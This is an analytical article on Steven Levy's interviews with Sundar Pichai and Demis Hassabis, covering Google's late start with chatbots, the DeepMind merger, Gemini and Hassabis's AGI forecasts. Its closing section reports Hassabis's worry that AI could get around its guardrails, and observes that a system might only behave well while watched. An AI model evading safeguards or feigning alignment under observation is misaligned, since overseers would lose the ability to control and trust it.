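# Steven Levy's interviews with Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai on Google's AI

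## Steven Levy and his reporting on Google's AI work

Steven Levy is an American technology journalist and editor at large at the magazine WIRED who wrote a well-known history of Google. In September 2023 he interviewed Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about the company's late start with AI chatbots, the merger of its two AI laboratories and its upcoming AI model, Gemini. In June 2025 he interviewed Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, about when machines might match human intelligence and what good or harm would follow. Levy had first met Google's founders in 1999, and he came to both interviews having written in 2011 that they had wanted to build AI from the start.

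### The laboratories and the terms

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Its early programs learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, without instructions. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Two years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one.

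Google also had its own AI research group, Google Brain. Vanian (2016) wrote in the Fortune article *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future* that Google Brain's work contributed to people's search results and driving directions. In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind.

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference between the prediction and the real fragment. After enough rounds, the model can write new text one fragment at a time. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on large language models. So does Google's assistant Gemini, which has the same name as the family of models it uses.

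Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, but definitions differ. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the engineering journal JPT, describes AGI as a hypothetical program that performs intellectual tasks at least as well as a human, without specifying the tasks or the human. Two people can therefore both predict AGI by 2030 and have quite different machines in mind. The definition was still unsettled in January 2026, when the newsletter writer Alex Kantrowitz published an interview with Hassabis that discussed what should count as AGI (Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*).

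### *In the Plex*

Levy has written about computers since the early 1980s. His first book, *Hackers* (1984), was about the early computer underground, and in 1995 he joined Newsweek as a technology writer. He tried Google's search engine in late 1998, praised it in the magazine the following February, and visited the company that Halloween, when its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were dressed as a Viking and a cow.

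That visit began the relationship behind *In the Plex*, Levy's 2011 book on Google. In 2007 the company invited him on a sixteen-day trip through Asia and Israel with a group of young product managers. Afterwards Page, Brin and then chief executive Eric Schmidt agreed to let him report from inside the company. Over two years he interviewed hundreds of current and former employees and sat in on product reviews, privacy meetings and the strategy sessions where senior executives approved or rejected projects.

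The book is mostly about search and advertising, but Levy also writes that the founders saw Google from the beginning as a means of using AI to augment humanity. The way the first version of Google worked helps explain why a search company would think this way. Page's method, PageRank, treated each link on the web as a vote for the page it pointed to. A vote from an important page counted for more, and a page was important if other important pages linked to it. This definition is circular, but it amounts to a very large system of equations, which Brin worked out how to solve. When the founders searched for "university", Google ranked Michigan first, ahead of Stanford, while the leading rival, AltaVista, ranked the Oregon Center for Optics first.

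PageRank produced this result by collecting the judgments of the people who had made the links, without any understanding of what a university is. In Google's early days, Page said that the company did not always give people what they wanted, and that doing so would require understanding every subject. He added that computer scientists called this "artificial intelligence". Brin said that Google should be as smart as the person using it.

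These remarks are good evidence of what the founders hoped for, and they came too early to be attributed to the fashion for AI after ChatGPT. But they are weak evidence that Google knew how to achieve this. Evgeny Morozov made a version of this complaint in *Don't Be Evil*, his review of the book for The New Republic. He granted that Levy had unrivalled access, but thought he paid very little attention to what scholars were saying about the feasibility and usefulness of AI, and called his celebration of the company's prowess "hagiographical". James Gleick was much warmer in *Sign at Google* (2011), in The New York Review of Books, where he judged the book the most authoritative account of Google so far.

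Both reviewers have a point, and they are mostly describing the same thing. Levy could explain the company's technology because its executives trusted him, and he says they gave him access because of their long relationship. But in the prologue he also describes a "blind spot" about what Google's technology did to privacy and property rights, and warns that a giant learning machine would have uncertain consequences for everyone. The Marginalian (2011) found clear affection for Page and Brin in the book, along with a sometimes grudging fairness about Google's failings. Readers can expect much the same in the later interviews, because Levy knows the company well enough to press its executives and likes the people who built it.

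### The 2016 article on machine learning

In 2014 Levy helped start Backchannel, an online technology magazine that was published on the platform Medium and later became part of WIRED. He interviewed Hassabis for it early on, years before their 2025 conversation. The blog Afflictor quoted from that interview, and a St. Cloud State University post with the interview's title, *The Deep Mind of Dennis Hassabis* (2015), is dated January 20 of that year.

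In June 2016 Levy published a long Backchannel article on Google's attempt to remake itself as a "machine learning first" company. In machine learning, an engineer supplies examples and a training method, and the computer finds the patterns instead of following rules the engineer wrote, as it does in ordinary programming. Greg Corrado, a co-founder of Google Brain, compared this to how a child learns to talk by hearing other people, without a linguist's instruction.

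According to figures from the article reported by 9to5Google, a news site that covers the company, Google invited 18 software engineers a year into its Machine Learning Ninja Program. They worked beside expert mentors for six months and then took the approach back to their own teams. Jeff Dean, who led Google's machine learning work, estimated that about 10% of its 25,000 developers were proficient in machine learning, and he wanted all of them to be.

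Ten percent of 25,000 is 2,500 people, which fits the "few thousand" that Dean mentions in a longer extract from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The estimate is still loose, and the extract includes no test for who counted as proficient. The training figure is firmer, but at 18 engineers a year the programme would have needed 1,250 years to reach the other 22,500. Boing Boing, a technology and culture blog, reported that Google was "aggressively" cycling the rest of its engineering teams through the programme, which is hard to reconcile with 18 places a year. Most retraining would have had to happen elsewhere, probably in the in-house course that Boing Boing also describes. Engineers had started it for one another, and it had grown into something like an internal online university.

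Other details show more commitment than the headcount does. Google had put its head of machine learning, John Giannandrea, in charge of Search, its most important product, designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, to run machine learning programs, and added a learned system, RankBrain, to its search engine. Search Engine Land's *Google uses RankBrain for every search, impacts rankings of “lots” of them* compared Dean's statements to Levy with Google's earlier ones. In October 2015, the company had acknowledged using RankBrain on a "large fraction" of the 15% of searches it had never seen before. Eight months later, Dean said that RankBrain played a part in every query and changed the order of results in many of them. Google rated it the third most useful of the hundreds of signals that decide a ranking, behind links and page content. Google's later account, *How AI powers great search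 results*, calls RankBrain the first deep learning model in Search (deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks) and says that it is still in use.

This brought Google some way towards what Page had described in the company's early days. Links still counted, but a system that had learned from data now helped work out what people meant. Levy called Google "characteristically fuzzy" about exactly how the system helped.

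The article also describes how Google dealt with a small version of a problem that became much larger with chatbots. Smart Reply, a feature of Google's email service Inbox, offered users three short answers to a message. In testing, it kept suggesting "I love you" when it could not tell what a message meant. Corrado said the team had made a mistake in what it asked the system to do, rather than a software bug, and he helped correct it. The experience gave Google some reason to be careful with programs that write freely.

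Levy's 2016 reporting described a company whose founders had always wanted AI, whose chief executive was already rethinking everything it did around machine learning (Pichai had said as much on an earnings call), and whose best-known product had begun to depend on it. It also showed that nine in ten of Google's engineers did not yet work with machine learning. This account was accurate as far as anyone can check, but it gave little hint that a much smaller company would be first to release a popular AI chatbot, an embarrassment Pichai had to explain in 2023.

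### What an edited interview can show

The 2023 and 2025 pieces are edited question-and-answer interviews, so they are a different kind of evidence from *In the Plex*. For the book's account of PageRank, Levy talked to Page about how he came to rank pages by their links. He also talked to Jon Kleinberg, who arrived at a similar method at IBM in 1996, and to Robin Li, a search engineer at a division of Dow Jones, who applied for a patent on his own version in June of that year. Stanford applied for the PageRank patent in January 1998. An interview with Page alone could easily have led readers to think he was the only inventor.

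An interview of this kind relies on one person's account, and the published text is usually shorter than the conversation. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis's Q&A With Big Technology on AI*, Kantrowitz (2024) says he edited the conversation "lightly for length and clarity". This notice is honest and common, but readers cannot tell from it which exchanges he cut.

Such an interview works well as a record of an executive's public position. He speaks under his own name on a known date, so anyone can later compare his words with what he and his company did. Readers can also see which objections the interviewer raised and whether the executive answered them, conceded something or changed the subject. This is useful when the executive runs a large AI project, because such executives' speeches and company announcements seldom include the objections.

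An interview cannot settle whether a forecast is sound. When Hassabis says how soon AGI may arrive, readers learn what he believes, or at least what he is willing to predict in public. His grounds lie in research results, many of them from inside his own company, that a journalist cannot test in an interview. He is better informed than almost anyone, but he has also spent his career trying to build AGI. One of Levy's earlier interviews shows why such predictions shouldn't be read as timetables. In a 2004 conversation that Gleick quotes from Levy's book, Page told Levy that people would eventually have an implant that supplied the answer when they thought about a fact. Page gave no date, so nobody can say he was wrong, but more than twenty years later Google sells no such implant.

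Goals and promises also have to be checked against what a company does later. In 2016, Dean wanted an entirely proficient workforce, but only Google's later training and hiring could show whether he got it. If an executive promises to release AI responsibly, the evidence that matters is what the company later releases and what precautions it takes.

The quotations below from Levy's 2023 and 2025 interviews also have a limit: they come from other outlets' reports, which pick the striking lines. Coverage of the 2016 article shows the problem this can cause. 9to5Google led with the training programme. Search Engine Land, whose readers try to raise websites in Google's rankings, picked out RankBrain. Boing Boing emphasised the idea of an AI that does not think like a human. These were all reasonable choices, but each report gave a different impression of the article.

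Outlets also make mistakes. Boing Boing dates *In the Plex* to 2012, but Kirkus Reviews gives April 12, 2011. More seriously, 9to5Google attributes to Carson Holgate, a trainee in the Ninja program, a passage calling machine learning the true path to giving computers human and even superhuman powers. The Lowy Institute's longer extract presents the same words as Levy's own narration. The misattribution makes it seem that a young engineer was repeating the company's enthusiasm, when an experienced reporter was endorsing it.

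Reports of interviews often quote the answers and leave out the questions. Readers then miss much of an interview's value, because the pressure Levy put on Pichai or Hassabis is in his questions. He may have raised a particular objection even if no outlet mentions it.

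## Sundar Pichai's 2023 interview on Google's late start, the merger and Gemini

Google turned 25 in September 2023, and Pichai marked the month with a public letter and an interview with Levy. In the letter, Pichai wrote that AI might prove bigger than the internet itself, and he called Google's chatbot Bard "an early experiment". He didn't mention OpenAI or Microsoft. Levy asked him about both, and WIRED ran the interview as *Sundar Pichai on Google's AI, Microsoft's AI, OpenAI, and … Did We Mention AI?*

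### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's management declared a "code red", fearing that people would use the chatbot instead of Google's search engine. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, put ChatGPT's audience in April 2023 at more than 100 million people a month.

Google announced its answer, Bard, on February 6, 2023. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) said that "trusted testers" would get it first and promised a wider release within weeks. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, a conversational language model Google had unveiled two years earlier. The small version needed less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback.

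The next day Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, built on an OpenAI model. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Nilay Patel of The Verge that he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance". According to Business Insider, he then added, "I want people to know that we made them dance". That week, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system in a public demonstration. Prakash blames the error for a $100 billion fall in Google's market value, though investors were also weighing Microsoft's launch.

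Google opened a waiting list for Bard in March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. Shortly before, it had asked employees to try the chatbot, and Bloomberg obtained some of their comments. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes one employee who called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third that its answers on scuba diving would probably end in serious injury or death. 9to5Google quotes one more employee, who wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch".

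### Pichai's answers to Levy

When Levy raised Nadella's taunt, Pichai replied that in cricket you "let the bat do the talking". He said Google had always had competitors and had seen Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri arrive. OnMSFT's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai’s response to Satya Nadella’s ‘we made Google dance’* (2023) gives his full reply. Pichai also said he had been thinking since late 2022 about how to bring generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) into search in a way that made sense for users. Search Engine Land's *Google CEO on SGE and Search evolution* noted that ChatGPT came out at that time.

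Pichai wasn't sure that launching first would have worked out as well for Google, because the company could do more once people had seen how such a product worked. He predicted that it "really won't matter in the next five to 10 years" and said that Google was still being "deliberate where we need to be".

By September Google had released Bard, merged its two AI laboratories and put them to work on a new family of models. Pichai was calm about having come second, but his company was hurrying, so OnMSFT's conclusion that Google was happy to watch and learn can't be right.

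Levy also pressed Pichai on advertising, which pays for Google's search engine. Google was testing the Search Generative Experience, which put an AI-written answer on the results page. Levy pointed out that such an answer differs from a list of links, and that users might not know whether an advertiser had paid for it. Pichai answered that Google would still show the websites behind an answer and would keep a space for ads, particularly on commercial searches. He compared the change to the move from desktop computers to phones and said early tests made him confident. Search Engine Land was unconvinced. Google had released no figures on how often people clicked through from AI answers, and it had added links to websites in those answers only on August 30, after months of pressure from publishers and search marketers.

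Neither report quotes Pichai on the merger, Gemini or regulation. His position on those subjects comes from Google's announcements and from what he told other interviewers.

### Whether a late start matters

Pichai has a good historical case. Google wasn't the first company to offer search, email or a browser, as he told Emily Chang in an interview reported by BNN Bloomberg (2024). Pastis (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai*, recalls that Google released its Android phone software a year after Apple's first iPhone, and that Android led the world within a few years. Each time, another company had shown what people wanted, and Google then reached more of them.

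Google was well placed to do so again. In 2017 its researchers had published the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. It made its own AI chips, and six of its products had more than two billion users each, about twenty times ChatGPT's monthly audience that spring. In June 2023 Pichai told Bloomberg that he felt better prepared for AI than Google had been for phones.

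Nadella soon gave some support to this. *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (Oreskovic, 2023) covers his testimony at Google's antitrust trial that October, when he complained about Google's hold over search in everyday life. Microsoft had an interest in making Google look unbeatable at the trial. But *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (The Decoder, 2023) reports that he also called his earlier challenge "exuberance", an admission that gains an executive little.

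Bing's failure, however, is evidence only that people who want a search engine stay with Google. The greater danger was that they would ask a chatbot instead, and OpenAI had the early chatbot users. Pichai started Bard with a small model because he thought more users would mean more feedback, and so a better product. By the same logic, ChatGPT's 100 million users were helping OpenAI improve while Bard still had a waiting list.

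The comparison with phones also has a weakness, because phones put the same links and ads on a smaller screen, whereas an AI-written answer can spare the user the click that an advertiser pays for. Levy's question about ads concerned this difference, and Pichai answered by citing test results that Google hadn't published.

In October 2025 Pichai offered two more precedents. NDTV quotes him comparing ChatGPT's arrival to YouTube's, which "came out of nowhere" while Google was working on video search, and to Instagram's, which surprised Facebook. These examples help his case less than he seems to have thought, because Google then bought YouTube and Facebook bought Instagram, but Google could hardly have bought OpenAI, which Microsoft was already funding.

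Pichai was probably right that Google could recover from a late start, but he had much less reason to say that the delay would do it no lasting harm. His prediction looked five to ten years ahead, to between 2028 and 2033, so it is still open, although by May 2026 Windows Latest's *Microsoft once said they will make Google dance* was treating Nadella's boast as having turned out badly for Microsoft.

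### The merger and the first Gemini models

Google had two laboratories that worked differently. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that colleagues tended to see DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in Google's products. Google's own research division had produced the transformer. Pichai and Hassabis announced the merger in *Google DeepMind* on April 20, 2023.

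Hassabis took charge of the combined unit and of Google's most capable general AI systems. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and advising both the new unit and Google Research. Google Research continued under James Manyika, working on subjects such as algorithms, privacy and quantum computing. Google called Dean's role "elevated", but two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that he was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be true, since Dean would also lead the most important technical projects, starting with a series of multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text.

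Pichai said that one team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate" progress and help Google build AI more safely. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, was blunter with his staff. He wrote that they needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making, which suggests he thought the organisation didn't have enough of these. He also set up a scientific board under Koray Kavukcuoglu to oversee the unit's research. Patel (2023), in *Google’s Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft*, asked Pichai why and how he had decided on the merger. Patel recorded the interview in May, the day after Google's developer conference.

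Brain and DeepMind had begun working together before the merger. The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in* notes that The Information had reported in March that the two were collaborating on a secret project called Gemini. The merger therefore put one person in charge of a collaboration that was already under way, so it doesn't fully explain the result.

That result came on December 6, 2023, less than three months after Levy's interview appeared. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, called it the "first realization" of what they had wanted from the merger. Gemini 1.0 came in three sizes. Nano ran on Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone and Pro went into Bard that day, while Ultra, the largest, was due in early 2024. Google reported that Ultra beat the best existing results on 30 of 32 standard tests. It also scored 90% on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem-solving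 in 57 subjects, making it the first model to outdo human experts on that test.

These scores were for Ultra, but the model Google released to the public was Pro. Casey Newton, who interviewed Pichai and Hassabis about the launch for Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, judged Pro to be Google's answer to GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT had launched with a year earlier. Ultra was meant to compete with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. By these comparisons, Google was still about a year behind in what it offered the public, though its researchers had come closer in the laboratory.

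### The call for a six-month pause

In late March 2023 Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Pichai responded that week on Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast that Newton hosts with Kevin Roose. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the hosts asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers to tell them to stop. Pichai asked what that would achieve if other companies carried on, and said a pause couldn't work "without getting governments involved".

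This is a fair objection to one company stopping alone, but the signatories wanted every laboratory to stop, and they had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't agree quickly. Pichai didn't back a moratorium, although he said that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. He had commercial reasons both to oppose a pause and to welcome one, since it might have delayed Gemini, which Google meant to compete with GPT-4, but would also have held back OpenAI.

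He was more definite about particular harms. In April he told Scott Pelley of the CBS programme 60 Minutes that there had to be laws with consequences for people who make harmful deepfake videos. In December Newton reminded him of an earlier remark that he wouldn't mind if AI development slowed a little. Pichai said there would be moments when everyone could "take a breather", but he didn't say what would cause one.

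### Caution or slow execution

Pichai often presented Google's pace as a matter of responsibility. PYMNTS quotes him writing in 2023 that "the race to build AI responsibly" mattered even more than getting AI into products. For example, he told Bloomberg in June that parents ask Google how much Tylenol to give a three-year-old, and that Google has to get the answer right.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding back a finished product or hasn't finished it. If caution explains Google's delay, the company probably had a usable chatbot before November 2022 and kept to the same safety standard after a competitor launched. If slow execution explains it, the chatbot probably needed more work, and Google's leaders were probably trying to fix how their teams worked together.

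There is evidence that Google was cautious. It showed LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it as a public chatbot. In The Star's *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023), which carries the same Bloomberg report, employees say that before ChatGPT the company was wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of putting it into search. These employees were criticising Google, so they had little reason to flatter it. CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* reported that a few employees had quit, some because they thought Google was releasing AI too slowly.

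The evidence of slow execution comes largely from Google's own leaders, including Hassabis in his note to staff and Pichai in 2025. Pichai said that Google might have launched its own chatbot a few months later "in a different world", but that the version it had in 2022 still had many problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai*, he also said the model gave answers that could be dangerous and hadn't had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and engineers train the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. So the chatbot was unsafe partly because Google hadn't finished it, and the two explanations overlap.

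Bard's launch is harder to reconcile with caution. The comments that Bloomberg obtained came from a test meant to find faults, and Google may have corrected some of them before the release. It also called Bard an experiment and kept it separate from the main search engine. Still, bad diving advice was as dangerous in March 2023 as it had been in November 2022, but the competition had changed, and so had the public's tolerance for mistakes. Pichai came close to saying this himself. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that he thought Google faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI, and that after ChatGPT he "knew the window had shifted". A company that worries about its reputation will often protect its users too, but it can become less careful once a rival has made mistakes seem normal.

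Google delayed two more releases later in 2023, but only the second delay suggests restraint. In June it postponed Bard's European launch because regulators had privacy concerns. In December it held back Gemini Ultra while outside experts tried to make it misbehave, even though the model had record scores and Google had strong commercial reasons to release it. Google was also still refining the model with human feedback, so some of the wait was ordinary engineering.

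## Demis Hassabis's 2025 interview on AGI, its benefits and its risks

Levy's interview with Hassabis appeared in WIRED in June 2025. Levy had pressed Pichai mainly about competitors and products, but he and Hassabis discussed what would happen if the AI laboratories succeeded. Hassabis had won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which gave him some authority on AI and medicine. Most reports of the interview concentrate on his predictions, but they also include one of Levy's sharper objections, that rich countries already have plenty and share it badly.

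### A 50% chance in five to ten years

Hassabis put the chance of reaching AGI in the next five to ten years at 50%, according to Wilkins's article *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us “Colonize the Galaxy”* on the technology site Futurism. He also said DeepMind was "dead on track", according to Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society*.

A single probability with two dates can be read in more than one way. Suppose, for simplicity, that AGI has the same chance p of arriving in each year until it comes. The chance that it still hasn't come after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. If Hassabis meant 50% within five years, (1 − p)⁵ = 0.5 and p is about 13%. If he meant 50% within ten years, (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5 and p is about 7%. The chance of AGI within five years is 50% on the first reading and 29% on the second, and the chance within ten years is 75% on the first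 and 50% on the second.

His other statements that year favour the faster reading. In July he told the podcast host Lex Fridman that he saw about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). In May, when he and Sergey Brin were asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030, Brin said just before and Hassabis said just after (Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*, 2025). His estimate had hardly changed a year later, when he predicted AGI in four years, or even sooner (Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

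The constant yearly chance of AGI arriving is a simplifying assumption that Hassabis probably wouldn't accept. He told Fridman that the odds were about even between AGI needing new ideas and enlarging existing systems being enough, and that Google DeepMind divided its resources roughly equally between the two. If AGI needs a breakthrough or two, its yearly chance of arriving is low until they come and much higher afterwards.

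"Dead on track" refers to an old prediction. The Decoder reports that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years, and that Hassabis still considers this about right. That would be 2030, so the project is on track only if AGI comes near the early end of Hassabis's range, and would be five years late if it comes in 2035.

Hassabis's forecast is bolder than it looks because he defines AGI strictly. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), a TIME interview from April, he said that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities humans have. As a test, he asked whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the 1900s could have come up with general relativity. Solving a famous mathematical problem would not be enough, because AGI would also have to think of problems worth solving. He suggested to Fridman that a few hundred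 leading experts might spend a month or two looking for an obvious flaw in the system. When Perrigo mentioned that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AGI sooner, Hassabis answered that some people had watered down the definition, and that raising money was one possible reason. He therefore disagrees with them partly about what AGI is, though his own company also gains from optimism about AI.

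Fortune conveyed little of this to its readers. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, gives the range correctly in the body and says that DeepMind will "possibly" create AGI in that time. The headline keeps only the early date and presents it as settled, though the chance of AGI by then is 50% on the faster reading of the forecast and 29% on the slower one. Wilkins was scornful of Hassabis but reported this forecast more carefully, keeping the 50% that Burleigh and Windows Central left out.

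### The argument for radical abundance

Hassabis thinks that AGI could bring "radical abundance", a phrase he had used with Perrigo as early as 2022. His argument starts from what he calls "root-node problems", where solving one makes it possible to solve many others. The examples he gave Levy were curing terrible diseases, lengthening healthy lives and finding new sources of energy.

Most of the economic benefit Hassabis describes comes from cheap energy, as he explained to Perrigo. If AI helps scientists achieve nuclear fusion, much better batteries or new superconductors, which carry electricity without loss, energy would cost almost nothing. Countries with a coast could make fresh water from the sea, which they already know how to do but most can't afford. They could also split sea water into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel, and cheap fuel would make it practical to mine asteroids.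 Once resources were no longer scarce, one person's gain need not be another's loss. Hassabis believes that scarcity is a major source of conflict and inequality, so people would have less reason to be selfish. NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO Predicts AI-Powered Humanity Will 'Colonise The Galaxy' Starting 2030* quotes him telling Levy that AI would make "things feel like a non-zero-sum game".

The engineering steps in Hassabis's argument are stronger than his claim that abundance would make people more generous. Desalination works today, and he is right that cheaper energy would spread it. But fusion reactors, desalination plants and rockets are expensive to build even if they cost little to run, so "basically zero" is too low a price to expect for energy. Levy challenged the claim about generosity directly, pointing out that the Western world already has "unbelievable abundance" but doesn't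 distribute it fairly.

Hassabis conceded that people had not been good at collaborating. As an example, he said that people go on destroying natural habitats partly because saving them would require sacrifices. Perrigo had raised much the same objection in April, saying that someone would still get rich from mining the asteroids and that land would still be finite. Hassabis replied that abundance would remove one large cause of inequality, and that politics would have to deal with the desire for power. He said he hadn't spent much time on the question, "although probably I increasingly should".

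The best reply Hassabis could make builds on the habitat example. Even in the wealthy West, generosity requires sacrifice, because land left as forest can't grow crops, and a tax that feeds one family leaves another with less to spend. If abundance made these sacrifices very small, even fairly selfish people might agree to them without having to become better people. This argument is reasonable for water and electricity, but it fails for anything people value because others lack it, such as power, status or a house in a particular street.

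Abundance from AGI would make sharing easier, but most people would have less power to demand a fair share. Perrigo reminded Hassabis that citizens won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and suggested that AGI might take both powers away. Amodei made a similar point in May in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), saying that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create. Hassabis answered Perrigo that "maybe we have to evolve to something else that's better", and that the world would need a new political philosophy. His answer is candid, but it leaves other people to work out the hardest part, which is how those with less power would secure a fair share.

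In July he went a little further, telling Fridman that society might need a "universal basic provision", which would give everyone certain services and let people who wanted more earn it with rare skills. He still thought that creating the resources came before distributing them. But people decide who owns the reactors and the AI systems while they are building them, which may settle much of the distribution before the abundance arrives. The Industrial Revolution is a discouraging precedent. According to PC Gamer, Hassabis conceded in an August interview with The Guardian that it did not spread its benefits equally.

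Wilkins asked why the technology industry's billionaires don't skip AGI and spend their fortunes on abundance now. The question is partly unfair to Hassabis, because money can't buy a cure that nobody has discovered, but it is fairer when applied to food and housing, which money can already buy.

### Colonising the galaxy from 2030

Hassabis told Levy that if all this happened, people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". He added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030."

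Wilkins answered that even if someone built AGI within a year, and it immediately invented and launched a ship that flew at the speed of light, the ship couldn't reach even the nearest star to the Sun by 2030. That star, Proxima Centauri, is more than four light-years away, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. The distances are right, but Hassabis had said "begin", which doesn't require the ship to arrive by 2030.

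A better objection is that Hassabis said he thought colonisation would begin in 2030, which his own AGI forecast makes unlikely. AGI would have to arrive earlier, solve the energy problem and leave people time to build the ships. With the same constant yearly chances, counted from June 2025, AGI had about a 47% chance of arriving before 2030 on the faster reading of his forecast and about 27% on the slower one. By his own odds, even the first condition was more likely to fail than to be met, and the later steps can only lower the chance of colonisation beginning in 2030.

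He may have meant that the era of human flourishing would begin in 2030 and that the starships would come much later. His other interviews make this more plausible. He told Perrigo that the infrastructure for mining asteroids would take decades to build, although in the same conversation he imagined people "traveling the stars" in about ten years. He was vaguer with Fridman, saying that humanity would reach the stars "in the full sense of time". But 2030 is early even for the start of that era, which he put 10 to 15 years away in February 2026, according to *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

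Hassabis was probably speaking loosely when he gave the date, but it was the most widely reported line of the interview. Fortune, Futurism and NDTV all put it in their headlines, so people who read only those saw the prediction that fits worst with everything else he said that year.

### Jobs and the robot nurse

Levy's interview came out about a week after Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Amodei told Axios that he thought AI companies and governments were "sugar-coating" the threat, and floated a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue that AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. The Axios article also describes how the losses might happen. Employers would stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally give the remaining work to AI agents, programs that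 carry out tasks on their own.

Hassabis was much calmer. He told Levy that new technology generally creates new and better jobs, and that AI tools would make people so productive that they would be almost a little superhuman. He expected humans to keep some work because people would want them to. "You wouldn't want a robot nurse", he said, because human empathy is part of the care.

Nursing is a good example of a job that people might choose to protect, as is teaching small children. But the example has little bearing on Amodei's warning, which was about junior work in fields like law, finance and software. Clients don't usually ask for empathy from the person who checks a contract. Patients may also insist less on human nurses than Hassabis expects if those nurses are scarce or expensive.

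His appeal to history has a more basic problem. When machines took over weaving and farm work, people moved to jobs that the machines couldn't do. By Hassabis's definition, AGI will have all the cognitive abilities people have, so it could do most of the new office jobs as well. He had told Perrigo that in the next few years people would manage AI agents and leave them the mundane work, but that after AGI the questions would become how to distribute the gains fairly and how people would find meaning. The remarks to Levy that the press quoted fit the years before AGI much better than the years after it.

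Hassabis told Fridman that AI's effect might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and come ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century, which would make it harder for society to cope. A paralegal might have only a few years to learn another trade, rather than the generations that weavers' families had. He was more guarded with CNN in the week of the WIRED interview. Eadicicco and Stewart, in *Google’s DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about*, quote him as saying that better jobs usually replace the lost ones, but adding, "We'll see if that happens this time."

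The limited evidence since then supports him. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei had already begun to describe the future of work differently by May. However, Amodei's original warning allowed up to five years, so the period it covers runs until 2030. And if employers begin by hiring fewer beginners, job openings for young people could fall well before the national unemployment rate rises.

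### Two risks and a pause

Windows Central quotes Hassabis as worrying a lot about two risks. The first is that individuals or "rogue nations" might misuse AGI. The second is that AI might become powerful and independent enough to get around its guardrails.

He had described the same two risks to Perrigo in April, in more detail. A system that searches for medicines could search for poisons instead if someone reversed its goal. It is hard to keep such a system from dangerous people while letting scientists use it, and he told Fridman that he had not heard a clear solution. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download has no practical way to control who uses it. To keep AI from escaping control, he wanted guardrails that even a highly capable, self-improving system could not move. In an April interview with 60 Minutes, he proposed giving AI systems a value system and guidance, much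 as one teaches a child (CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*). This describes an aim but no way to check whether a system has absorbed the values or only behaves well while people are watching.

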